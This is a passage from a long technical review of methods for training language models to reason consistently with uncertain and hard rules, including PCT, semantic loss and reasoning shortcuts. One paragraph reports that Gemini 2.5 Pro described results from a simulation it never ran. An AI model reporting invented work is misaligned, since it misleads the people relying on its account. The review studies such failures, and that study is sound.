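Nafar and colleagues also report that, with PCT, the score for intermediate facts rose from about 50% to over 90% at a tolerance of 0.25. This is the largest improvement in their experiments and the one most relevant to explainability. But the score is labeled CS25 in the body of the paper and CA25 in the heading of the corresponding appendix. CA25 would mean that over 90% of the intermediate answers are roughly right, while CS25 would mean that they roughly fit the model's other answers and could still be wrong.

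Either way, the tolerance is loose. The correct answer for "Mike is a child of David" is 0.135, and any answer from 0 to 0.385 would pass. That may be enough to tell a reader whether the model rates a step as likely, but not which number it multiplied.

### Gains on RuleTaker-pro

When Nafar and colleagues removed the rules from RuleTaker-pro, the models' predictions were no better than random guesses, so this dataset is the better test of reasoning with stated rules.

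The main results use *cross-entropy* as the task loss, a standard loss that penalises confident wrong answers heavily. CA1 here is the average over questions of all depths.

| Maximum training depth | CA1 without PCT (%) | CA1 with PCT (%) | CS1 without PCT (%) | CS1 with PCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 39.5 | 35.7 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 41.1 | 16.2 | 34.5 |
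| 5 | 33.8 | 37.6 | 20.7 | 35.2 |

In Nafar and colleagues' table, constraint satisfaction fell by 6% in the model trained to depth 1 and rose by 19%, 113% and 70% in the other three. But they describe "a sharp increase of about 50%" in all the models. That figure may be the average of the four changes, which is 49%. Later in the paper, they acknowledge the fall at depth 1 and suggest that this model is worse at processing deeper questions.

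Models trained with PCT still violate most constraints. The best one satisfies 44.9% of them to within 0.01. The model trained on the full range of depths satisfies 35.2%, so its answers about a rule's premise and conclusion fit the rule's probability about one time in three. Even with a tolerance of 0.10, PCT models satisfy only 45.6% to 49.7% of constraints, depending on training depth.

The largest gain in accuracy, from 20.4% to 41.1%, is probably due in part to a weak baseline. Without PCT, the model trained to depth 3 did far worse on CA1 than the models trained to depth 2 or 5, even though its CA10 was about the same. Its answers were about as close to the correct values as those of the other models, but seldom exact. The tables give one figure per model and don't show how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain another run would reproduce.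 In the other three models, CA1 changed by −0.2, +1.2 and +3.8 points.

Models trained with cross-entropy also tend to give answers that are either almost exact or far off. The PCT model trained to depth 5 gets 37.6% of answers within 0.01 of the correct value, and only 52.9% within 0.1. The many "always" and "never" rules could explain this, because they produce answers of exactly 0 or 1. Nafar and colleagues do not score those questions separately, so their tables don't show how often a model gets an answer like 0.72 right.

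They also trained models with *mean squared error*, a task loss that uses the squared distance from the correct probability. These results are less favourable to PCT. Without PCT, the model trained to depth 5 gave 74.8% of its answers within 0.10 of the correct probability, the highest CA10 in the paper. PCT lowered this to 68.7%. For someone who needs a reasonable estimate rather than an exact one, the best model in these experiments was trained without the penalty.

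In the same model, PCT raised CA1 from 26.0% to 34.3%, while CS1 went from 12.9% to 13.0%. The model gave exact answers more often, but its answers didn't fit together any better, so better agreement between the steps did not produce the gain. Nafar and colleagues think that models trained with this loss make small errors on early steps, and that these errors grow as the probabilities multiply along the chain.

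### Deeper questions, several paths and a new dataset

High scores on puzzles of this kind have been misleading before. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* that early models were almost perfect on hard-rule puzzles in simplified English, but later work found that their performance dropped when the kind of text changed. Tests that differ from the training conditions are therefore more informative, and Nafar and colleagues ran three of them.

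The first test used longer chains than the models were trained on. With PCT, the model trained to depth 2 improved by 1.6 points at depth 3, 3.4 points at depth 4 and 3.7 points at depth 5, all on CA1. These gains are small but grow with depth. The model trained to depth 3 improved by about 20 points on depths outside its training, but it also improved by about 21 points on the depths it was trained on, which looks more like recovery from the weak baseline than a special ability to extend chains. The model trained to depth 1 got worse at depths 3, 4 and 5, by between 0.9 and 2.9 points. Puzzles of depth 1 have no second step, so training on them with the penalty could do little to improve chaining.

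Next they compared questions that have one path to the answer with the 20% that have several. PCT has no correct constraint for questions with several paths, so success on them would suggest that the model had learned something more general than the formula in the penalty. The figures are again CA1 with cross-entropy.

| Maximum training depth | One path, without PCT (%) | Several paths, without PCT (%) | One path, with PCT (%) | Several paths, with PCT (%) |
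|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 34 | 41 | 36 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 40 | 38 |
| 5 | 34 | 32 | 37 | 36 |

PCT improved results on both kinds of question. Nafar and colleagues say that it also made the gap between them negligible, but the gap barely changed, from 5, 2 and 2 points without PCT to 5, 2 and 1 with it. The models had also trained on questions with several paths, with ProbLog's correct answers, so they didn't have to work out how to combine two paths from examples with only one.

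Finally, they trained models on RuleTaker-pro before fine-tuning them on RuleBERT. Extra training data can help by itself, so they included a control trained on RuleTaker-pro without PCT. The table shows binary accuracy on RuleBERT, averaged over questions of depths 2 to 5.

| Maximum training depth | RuleBERT only (%) | RuleTaker-pro first, without PCT (%) | RuleTaker-pro first, with PCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
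| 2 | 75.3 | 72.8 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 73.7 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 75.0 |

PCT helped the model trained to depth 2 a great deal. For the models trained to depths 3 and 5, ordinary training on the extra data did slightly better on average. Individual results varied widely. On depth-5 questions, the model trained to depth 3 scored 66.6% after PCT, below both the control (72.6%) and the model trained only on RuleBERT (69.6%). The model trained to depth 5 reached 81.1% on the deepest questions after PCT, against 67.1% for the control.

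Constraint satisfaction on RuleBERT rose by about 4, 14 and 7 points after training with PCT and didn't change in the control. This suggests that consistency learned on one dataset can carry over to another, even where accuracy doesn't improve.

### Larger models, then and now

Nafar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the RuleTaker-pro questions without fine-tuning them. GPT-4 came within 0.01 of the correct answer on 41% of questions at depth 1 and 21% at depth 5. RoBERTa without PCT scored 44% and 28%. On RuleBERT, both GPT models did no better than chance.

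This comparison is now dated, and it favoured RoBERTa even at the time, because RoBERTa had learned from thousands of examples that "usually" means 0.90. In the instruction they quote, Nafar and colleagues told the GPT models to give a probability with two decimals but didn't give the adverbs' values, so a model that took "usually" to mean 0.85 would fail CA1 on the simplest question. They also tried asking for a chain of thought, but it made the results worse. In some cases, the model copied the pattern of the worked examples and used probabilities that weren't in the text.

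Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi later took a different approach in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (2024). They had models translate problems with stated probabilities into Python code or a probabilistic logic program instead, which improved accuracy without fine-tuning. *QUITE* (2024) uses a similar method for premises that contain either numbers or words such as "usually". A language model translates each premise into ProbLog, which then computes the answer. Unlike PCT, these systems have explicit steps.

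More recent models can often do the calculation themselves if they can write out their reasoning first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented proteins to classify. The prompt stated the starting probability of each of eight classes and how each behaved in experiments, and the model had to update the probabilities as results came in. Without written reasoning, every model they tried failed, and by the end the models gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability on average than an exact calculation did. With reasoning switched on, models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families came close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

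In a harder version, the probabilities had no simple formula and had to be simulated. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported results from a simulation that never took place. This invented step was readable but played no part in producing the answer. Once the model could run Python code, its answers were close to correct.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability, which is close to what constraint satisfaction measures. They used 30 groups of questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the groups contained a violation for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and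 to one group in 30 for the larger Gemma 4 model. RoBERTa answers each question in a separate run and can't see its earlier answers, so PCT is applied to the harder version of this task.

In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models tables of how often each outcome had occurred and told them not to write code. GPT-4.1-mini picked the most frequent outcome at least 96% of the time. But when models had to count raw observations, their performance fell sharply as the list grew. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a probability from labelled examples and choose the best action. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when the examples had at most one feature, but errors appeared as the number of features grew. When GPT-5.5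 was told the probability, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning on, and chose it 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning off.

The available evidence on long chains concerns hard rules. In *PrologMCP* (2026), o4-mini with reasoning was perfect through depth 4 and only slightly worse at depth 5, while GPT-4.1 without reasoning stayed below 80% at every depth. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests chains up to depth 22, in texts of up to tens of thousands of words. GPT-5.5, the best of eight reasoning models, fell to 67% at depth 20, and most of the others were no better than chance beyond depth 10.

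None of these studies used RuleTaker-pro. A 2026 reasoning model given the adverbs' values should be able to multiply up to five stated probabilities, though irrelevant rules and several paths might still cause errors. PCT now looks most useful for small models that must answer without writing anything first, and its claim about explainability also matters most for them.

### What was not tested

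Nafar and colleagues support their claim of "more explicit and explainable" reasoning with accuracy, constraint satisfaction, the score on intermediate facts and a few worked examples. They did not test the claim directly. Their paper contains no study with human readers, no analysis of the network's activations and no causal intervention.

Saeed and colleagues, who used the same base model, were more cautious and left "the development of explainable models" to future work. They mentioned two existing approaches, one that removes parts of the input to see whether the output changes and one that builds a proof one inference at a time. Nafar and colleagues came closest to the first approach when they compared models with and without the rules' text. But removing all the rules at once can show only whether a model needs them, not whether it combines them step by step.

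## Rewarding beliefs that satisfy hard rules

PCT adds an uncertain rule to the loss. The other main way of training a model on logic uses hard rules, which changes what the model's probabilities mean. In a PCT puzzle, the answer for "Dave is green" can be 0.90 even for a perfect model, because the text's rule has exceptions. If the rules are hard and the facts are settled, Dave is either green or not, so a perfect model would answer 0 or 1, and 0.90 only means that the model is fairly confident.

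### The probability that the rule holds

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned this confidence into a training signal. Their *semantic loss* considers every way of making the statements in a rule true or false. Each such combination is a *truth assignment*, and its probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its parts. The loss adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy the rule and takes minus the logarithm of the total:

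Semantic loss = −log (total probability of the assignments that satisfy the rule)

Take the rule "A implies B", and suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.3.

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | yes |

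The probabilities of the satisfying assignments add up to 0.37, so the loss is −log 0.37, or about 0.99. Raising B to 0.9 would increase the total to 0.91 and reduce the loss to 0.09. Lowering A to 0.1 instead would increase the total to 0.93 and reduce the loss to 0.07. Like the PCT penalty, the semantic loss compares a model's outputs with one another, so it doesn't show whether A or B was wrong. In this case, training would at first mostly raise B, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at A's probability of 0.9 and B's raw score receives a gradient three times as large as A's.

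Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of requirements and prove that, apart from a constant factor, no other function meets them all. So two ways of writing the same rule always give the same loss, which isn't true of soft logic. When Xu and colleagues tried two soft-logic versions of "exactly one of these labels is true", the first gave a score of 1 whatever the network's output was, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither was useful for training.

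### Adding a switch to an uncertain rule

The semantic loss cannot represent the 0.80 probability of the rule "Normally, if someone is green then they are round." As with soft logic, treating the rule as hard would push the answer for "round" above the correct 0.72.

One can make the rule hard by moving its uncertainty into a separate random choice. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) trace back to Laplace the principle that a probabilistic model consists of a deterministic system and independent random choices. ProbLog's hidden coin toss is one such choice. The rule becomes "If someone is green and the switch is on, then they are round", where the switch is on with probability 0.80. The designer has to keep that probability fixed during training, because otherwise the network could satisfy the rule by turning the switch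 off.

With only the switch added, the semantic loss is lowest when P(round) is 1, not 0.72. An assignment breaks the new rule only if Dave is green, the switch is on and he isn't round, so the assignments that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × (1 − P(round)), which rises with P(round). If the designer also adds the closed-world assumption, Dave is round exactly when he is green and the switch is on. The total is then 0.72 × P(round) + 0.28 × (1 − P(round)), which is also highest when P(round) is 1. The semantic loss therefore rewards full confidence in the more likely outcome, even though the correct answer to the puzzle is that outcome's probability.

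To get 0.72, the designer has to add up the probabilities of the worlds in which Dave is green and the switch is on, then train the model's answer towards that sum. For one rule with one premise, this is the same as the PCT constraint. The two methods differ when premises depend on the same fact, as in the earlier puzzle where Dave is cold and quiet only if he is green.

This kind of sum is called *weighted model counting*, because logicians call an assignment that satisfies a formula a "model" of it. In ProbLog's version, an uncertain item's weight is its probability. Fierens and colleagues give statements that follow from the rules a weight of 1, since they involve no further chance.

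Counting can also take account of evidence. An example program in *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* (2023) has four possible friendships, each with probability 0.5. Three of them matter here: Mary's with Pedro, Mary's with Tom, and Pedro's with Tom. People like their friends, and under a rule that holds with probability 0.8, they also like someone whom a friend likes. The worlds in which Mary likes Tom have a total weight of 0.60, and those in which she likes both men have a weight of 0.35. If she likes Tom, the probability that she likes Pedro is therefore 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 0.58, compared with 0.50 without the information about Tom. Her liking for Tom is evidence that she is friends with Pedro, because she may have come to like Tom through him. The PCT formula can't make this inference because it multiplies forwards from premises to conclusion.

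The switches also increase the computation needed for counting. A chain of five rules links six statements, which have 64 assignments, and adding five switches raises that to 2,048.

### Independent beliefs and the cost of counting

The semantic loss multiplies a model's beliefs together, which assumes they are independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) explains that this assumption is attractive because an independent model needs only n probabilities for n statements, while a model that can represent any combination of beliefs needs one for each of the 2ⁿ assignments of true or false.

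But separate probabilities don't show how beliefs depend on each other. Suppose all green people are round, and someone thinks there is a 90% chance that Dave is both green and round and a 10% chance that he is neither. This person is certain that the rule holds for Dave. A model that assigns the same separate probabilities, 0.90 to green and 0.90 to round, still gets a loss of 0.09, because the loss multiplies the probability that Dave is green by the probability that he isn't round (0.90 × 0.10). The loss reaches zero only if the model is certain that Dave isn't green or certain that he is round.

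Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this happens with every rule. An independent model minimises the semantic loss only if it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to enough statements to guarantee that the rule holds. In their example, the red and green lights of a traffic light are never on together. A model without evidence either way should be able to split its belief between "only red" and "only green", but the loss pushes it to rule out one of the lights.

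Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires dispute the conclusion. They argue that the bias appears because van Krieken and colleagues use only examples that satisfy the rule, while the original semantic loss also uses examples that violate it. They report that the bias did not appear when they trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits that included pairs breaking the rule. In these pairs, 1 stood for a light that was on and 0 for one that was off. However, each picture showed whether its light was on, so the networks had little uncertainty to represent. Also, a language model that learns rules about the world is usually given only rules that hold, which is the case the proof covers.

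Pushing a model towards certainty does little harm if every statement is true or false and other training data shows which. It would be a serious fault on RuleTaker-pro, where the right answer may be a probability such as 0.72.

The other difficulty is computation time. Twenty statements have about a million assignments, and nobody knows a method of weighted model counting that is fast for every rule. Xu and colleagues first compile the rule into a *circuit*, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same total without listing every assignment. Computing the loss and its gradient then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For "exactly one of three labels is true", the circuit needs only the three assignments that satisfy the rule. However, compiling some rules is very hard.

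### Language models that contradict themselves less

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) apply the semantic loss to language models. They ask a model whether a statement is true and take the probability of an answer such as "yes" or "true" as the model's belief in the statement. During training, they use these probabilities to compute the semantic loss for each rule. Each rule links only a few statements, so compiling it and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.

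The facts and rules come from BeliefBank, a collection of statements such as "an albatross is a bird". The training part has 1,072 facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. The test part has 12,636 facts about 85 others. BeliefBank also has 2,224 general rules, such as the rule that every bird is an animal.

Calanzone and colleagues first tested Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They compared it with ConCoRD, a system that uses a logic solver to correct a model's answers without changing the model. They measured factuality with the F1 score, and consistency as the share of rules that the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose premise the model labels true. On the test facts, ConCoRD scored 0.91 on both measures. After semantic-loss training on part of the facts, Macaw scored 0.96 on factuality and 0.99 on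 consistency.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts scored 0.03 on factuality. About 90% of the facts are false, and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. But this method did not use the rules, which contain information about conclusions missing from those facts. When Calanzone and colleagues trained on 75% of the full set of facts, including some of those conclusions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.97 and 0.98, and the semantic loss scored 0.95 and 0.98. The rules therefore helped most when labelled facts were scarce.

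They then trained Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, on different kinds of rules. One version learned implications, and another learned both implications and negations. The negation rule requires the model to accept either a statement or its denial, but not both. The table shows test scores averaged over four ways of wording the question. The last column averages six measures, including the three shown.

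| Model | Factuality | Obeys implications | Obeys negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Same, prompted for a chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 70B, no fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, semantic loss, implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
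| Llama 2 7B, semantic loss, combined rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The version trained on implications has the best factuality and almost never breaks an implication, but it gives the same answer to a statement and its denial 99% of the time. The version trained on the combined rules largely fixes this and has the best average, though its factuality is somewhat lower.

For the implication rules, Calanzone and colleagues also use the recorded truth value of the premise. If A is recorded as true, the loss counts only the assignment where A and B are both true, so the model can't reduce its loss by treating A as false. The loss then amounts, as they point out, to ordinary training on pairs of true statements, and the rule in effect supplies the label for B.

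The scores also depend on which words the model has to answer with, although a stable belief shouldn't. Calanzone and colleagues tested whether the implication-trained model obeys rules in reverse, from "not B" to "not A". It scored 0.07 when it had to answer "true" or "false" and 0.96 when it had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

### What held for unseen facts

The BeliefBank results involve new entities, but many resemble the ones in training. Calanzone and colleagues suggest this similarity helps explain the gains.

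A second test used ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and cars, and asked the model whether 432 narrower classes shared them. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 for the original model with two worked examples in the prompt. Consistency with negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42, so the model still failed that test more often than not. Its score on reversed rules fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

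The third test used EntailmentBank, a set of short scientific arguments in which several statements together support a conclusion. Of the three tests, it comes closest to multi-step reasoning. The implication-trained model scored 0.98 on arguments of every depth from 1 to 5, while the original model's score fell from 0.87 at depth 1 to 0.63 at depth 5.

That result gives little evidence that training on implications taught the model to follow an argument. Every statement in the test counts as true, so a model that accepts everything gets a perfect score. Of the implication-trained model's 2,635 answers, 2,557 were "yes", none were "no", and the rest were invalid. With the same wording, a version that had learned only the negation rule scored 0.99 at every depth, also without ever answering "no". The model trained on combined rules did reject some statements and scored about 0.68 at every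 depth, which is below the original model on short arguments and above it on long ones.

Calanzone and colleagues claim that their method makes models more factual and more consistent. They don't claim that it explains any answer. They write that it encourages a model "to perform exact probabilistic reasoning at training time", but the circuit does the exact calculation, using probabilities from the language model. After training, the model answers without the circuit. The researchers mention that training on invalid rules could lead to reasoning shortcuts, where a model meets its training objective in an unintended way.

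### More consistency than accuracy

Answers can become much more consistent without becoming much more accurate. In one of their early experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a small network to mark the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7% to 70%, and the share of fully correct paths from 6% to 29%. But the share of individual path segments labelled correctly fell from 86% to 83%.

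In a broader comparison, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, October 2026) trained neural networks on 18 tasks with and without the semantic loss. When the formula in the loss was equivalent to the correct rule, average F1 changed by 0.00 to 0.02, depending on who or what had written the formula. The gains were mostly on heavily constrained tasks, above all sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The sudoku gain is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. Without the semantic loss, sudoku F1 averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs.

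Consistency improved far more on some tasks. On a sushi-ranking task, the share of predictions that obeyed the rules rose from 0.06 to between 0.88 and 0.97, while F1 rose from 0.16 to at most 0.25. The networks had learned to produce valid rankings, but most of their choices were still wrong. On several simpler tasks, the networks already obeyed the rules over 98% of the time, so there was almost nothing for the loss to correct. One incorrect formula, which allowed only 2% of the valid assignments, lowered consistency by 0.23 and F1 by 0.05.

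Unlike the models that Calanzone and colleagues or Nafar and colleagues trained, each of these networks is a classifier built for one task. Language models' only role was to write some of the formulas. The average change in F1 therefore doesn't predict what the semantic loss would do for a language model. A classifier also produces all its labels in one run, so the loss acts on outputs that the network computes together. RoBERTa and Llama 2 judge one statement per run in these experiments, so training has to make separate runs agree.

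## How a model can satisfy the rules without the intended steps

Separate runs of a network can give answers that are consistent with one another but all wrong. The PCT penalty is zero whenever the answers fit the rules, and many sets of wrong answers fit them.

### One number stays free

Dave's chain links three statements through two constraints:

P(green) = 0.90 × P(big) and P(round) = 0.80 × P(green)

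If the model's answer to "Dave is big" is t, the first constraint requires 0.90t for green, and the second requires 0.80 × 0.90t = 0.72t for round. The constraints fix only the ratios between the answers, so the model can satisfy both with any t from 0 to 1.

| t | Dave is big | Dave is green | Dave is round | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0 |
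| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows score 100% on constraint satisfaction at any tolerance, but only the first is right. A model can produce the last row without any reasoning by answering 0 to everything. Longer chains have the same problem, because each further rule adds one statement and one equation, which still leaves one number free. A text with several unrelated starting facts leaves one number free for each.

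The task loss has to determine t, and one correct label can be enough. If the model learns to give "Dave is big" a probability of 1, the constraints set the later probabilities to 0.90 and 0.72. A label on the final answer also works here, since 0.72t equals 0.72 only if t is 1. This is the best case for PCT, because the designer labels only one end of the chain and the penalty trains the steps in between.

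However, the final answer often constrains the intermediate answers less than the starting fact does. If the last rule uses "never", the answer for round must be 0 whatever the model answers for green. If it uses "seldom", the right answer for round is 0.135, and a model that gives this answer satisfies the rule to within 0.10 with any answer for green above about 0.23. When a rule has two premises, the label fixes only their product. For an "always" rule whose conclusion has probability 0.36, the premises could have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, or 0.6 and 0.6.

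RuleTaker-pro does contain labels for starting facts. Based on Nafar and colleagues' counts for each depth, questions that need no rule make up about 62% of the training data for the model trained to depth 1 and 18% for the one trained to depth 5. Reading a stated fact from the text is easy, so t should rarely be far from 1 in these puzzles. The trained models also violate most constraints at the strictest tolerance, so few of their chains can match a row of the table exactly.

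A model that gets a ratio wrong can still reduce the penalty by lowering both answers. Suppose it gives 0.90 for green and 0.60 for round, a violation of 0.12. Halving both answers halves the violation to 0.06, although the ratio is as wrong as before. A model that answers 0.05 to everything passes every constraint at a tolerance of 0.10.

### Signs of this in PCT

Nafar and colleagues describe the problem in their error analysis, where they return to the big rabbit. Big rabbits are always green, green things always visit the lion, and whatever visits the lion visits the mouse with probability 0.85.

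| Case | Visits the lion | Visits the mouse | Fits the last rule? | Final answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without PCT | 1.00 | 0.50 | no | no |
| "Ideal" case with PCT | 1.00 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| "Problem" case | 0.59 | 0.50 | yes | no |
| "Worst" case | 0 | 0 | yes | no |

The three PCT cases correspond to t = 1, t = 0.59 and t = 0. If "usually" had its normal value of 0.90 instead of 0.85, the problem case would miss the constraint by 0.03 and pass only at the looser tolerances.

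This example checks only the last rule, so it overstates how much the penalty favours the problem case. The lion fact is itself the conclusion of an earlier rule. If the model still gives 1.00 to "The rabbit is green", lowering the lion fact's probability to 0.59 violates that earlier rule by 0.41. The original mistake violated the last rule by 0.35, so with equal multipliers the change would increase the total penalty. It would reduce the penalty only if the last rule's multiplier were sufficiently larger than the earlier rule's. To bring the penalty to zero without correcting the final answer, the model would have to lower the probabilities of the whole chain, including the statement that the rabbit is big, which the text gives as a fact.

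The measured evidence is that, for the model trained to depth 3, the mean answer over all test questions was 52% without PCT and 45% with it. Nafar and colleagues explain that lower probabilities make the constraints easier to satisfy. The correct answers in their test sets average between 48% and 50%, so the model's answers went from slightly too high on average to slightly too low. The average stayed far from zero, and the share of nearly exact answers doubled. But an average can't show which answers fell, and Nafar and colleagues don't report how many chains have the right ratios but the wrong values, which would be a direct measure. They do conclude that high constraint satisfaction doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

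### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic have studied a more general form of this problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) examines systems with two parts. A network called the concept extractor turns an input, such as a photograph, into concepts, such as "red light". Fixed logical rules then turn the concepts into an answer. The training data usually has labels only for the final answer. The paper defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

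*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case. A network sees pictures of two handwritten digits, reads each picture separately and gets feedback only on their sum. The training set has two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network can read the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, which add up to 9, and read the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, which add up to 5. It then gets every training label right while misreading every digit. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the labels. One is correct, and the other 59 are shortcuts.

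Shortcuts can produce false explanations. Both papers discuss a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, but the stated reason is a red light that isn't there. If engineers then reused the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when people are in the road.

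The 2023 paper gives a formula for counting shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the network's reading of them, and β the rules that turn concepts into a label. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of such readings, minus one for the intended reading, is the number of shortcuts. (The formula counts only readings without uncertainty. If two of these fit, then in systems based on probabilistic logic, mixtures of them can fit too.)

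Four things determine the number of shortcuts. The first is the rules. If the label is 2A + B for two yes-or-no concepts A and B, it reveals both, but if the label is "A or B", three of the four combinations give the same label. The second is the range of the training data. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the digit task forces the network to read 5 as 5, which then fixes 4, 3 and 2. The third is the training objective. An extra loss can require a second network to reconstruct each picture from the concepts, which stops the extractor from reading a 3 and a 5 as the same digit. The fourth is the extractor's architecture. When the label says only whether two bits differ, a network that reads both bits together has 15 shortcuts, while one that applies the same function to each bit separately has only one, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere.

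More data of the same kind does not help, because the counts already assume unlimited data.

### What carries over to a language model

The formal results depend on the two-part design and on three assumptions: the input determines the true concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the rules stay fixed while the extractor learns. Marconato and colleagues (2026) report that, with one further condition on how the rules treat uncertain concepts, a shortcut count of zero guarantees that any model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts. Although the semantic loss has no separate reasoning stage, they write that shortcuts without uncertainty "behave essentially the same" under it. They leave open whether large language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect the theory will need extending.

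RoBERTa has no concept extractor and no fixed rules, so the counts and the guarantee don't apply to PCT. The argument about t does apply, because it depends only on the answers and would hold for any model that gave the same ones.

The two designs' explanations can also fail in different ways. In the two-part car, the concept "red light" does make the car stop, but the concept can stand for the wrong thing. In a PCT model, the answer of 0.90 for "Dave is green" can be correct without affecting the answer of 0.72 for "Dave is round". So even a proof that only the correct answers satisfy a set of constraints would not show that the model uses its intermediate answers to reach the final one.

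A language model may not need the intermediate fact to answer a two-step question. Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work on such questions, such as where in the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The intended steps are to identify Tolkien and then find his birthplace, but a model can get the right answer by matching "Orange Free State" to Bloemfontein, without identifying Tolkien.

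### The paradox of learning to reason

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether a small language model would learn the intended steps when nothing prevented it. They used BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, and puzzles with hard rules. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and a set of rules. The model must decide whether another statement follows from them. The puzzles use fixed template wording and need at most six steps.

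BERT is large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer carries out one step of inference. This version solved every puzzle up to depth 10.

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT in the ordinary way on puzzles from two generators. One picks facts and rules at random and computes which statements follow. The other first sets which statements are true and then picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce any puzzle in the space, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well on either. They also trained a model on a mixture of the two and tested it on a variant of the second generator that gives true statements more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

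| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Truth first, more proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

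When the generator changes, the first model's accuracy at depth 6 drops from 95.5% to 57.3%, which is not far above guessing. Training on both generators fixed this, but the same problem appeared on the next variant.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to *statistical features*, properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules, because more statements tend to follow from a puzzle's facts when it has more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer is "true" for half the puzzles with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80, so a model can do well by, in effect, counting rules.

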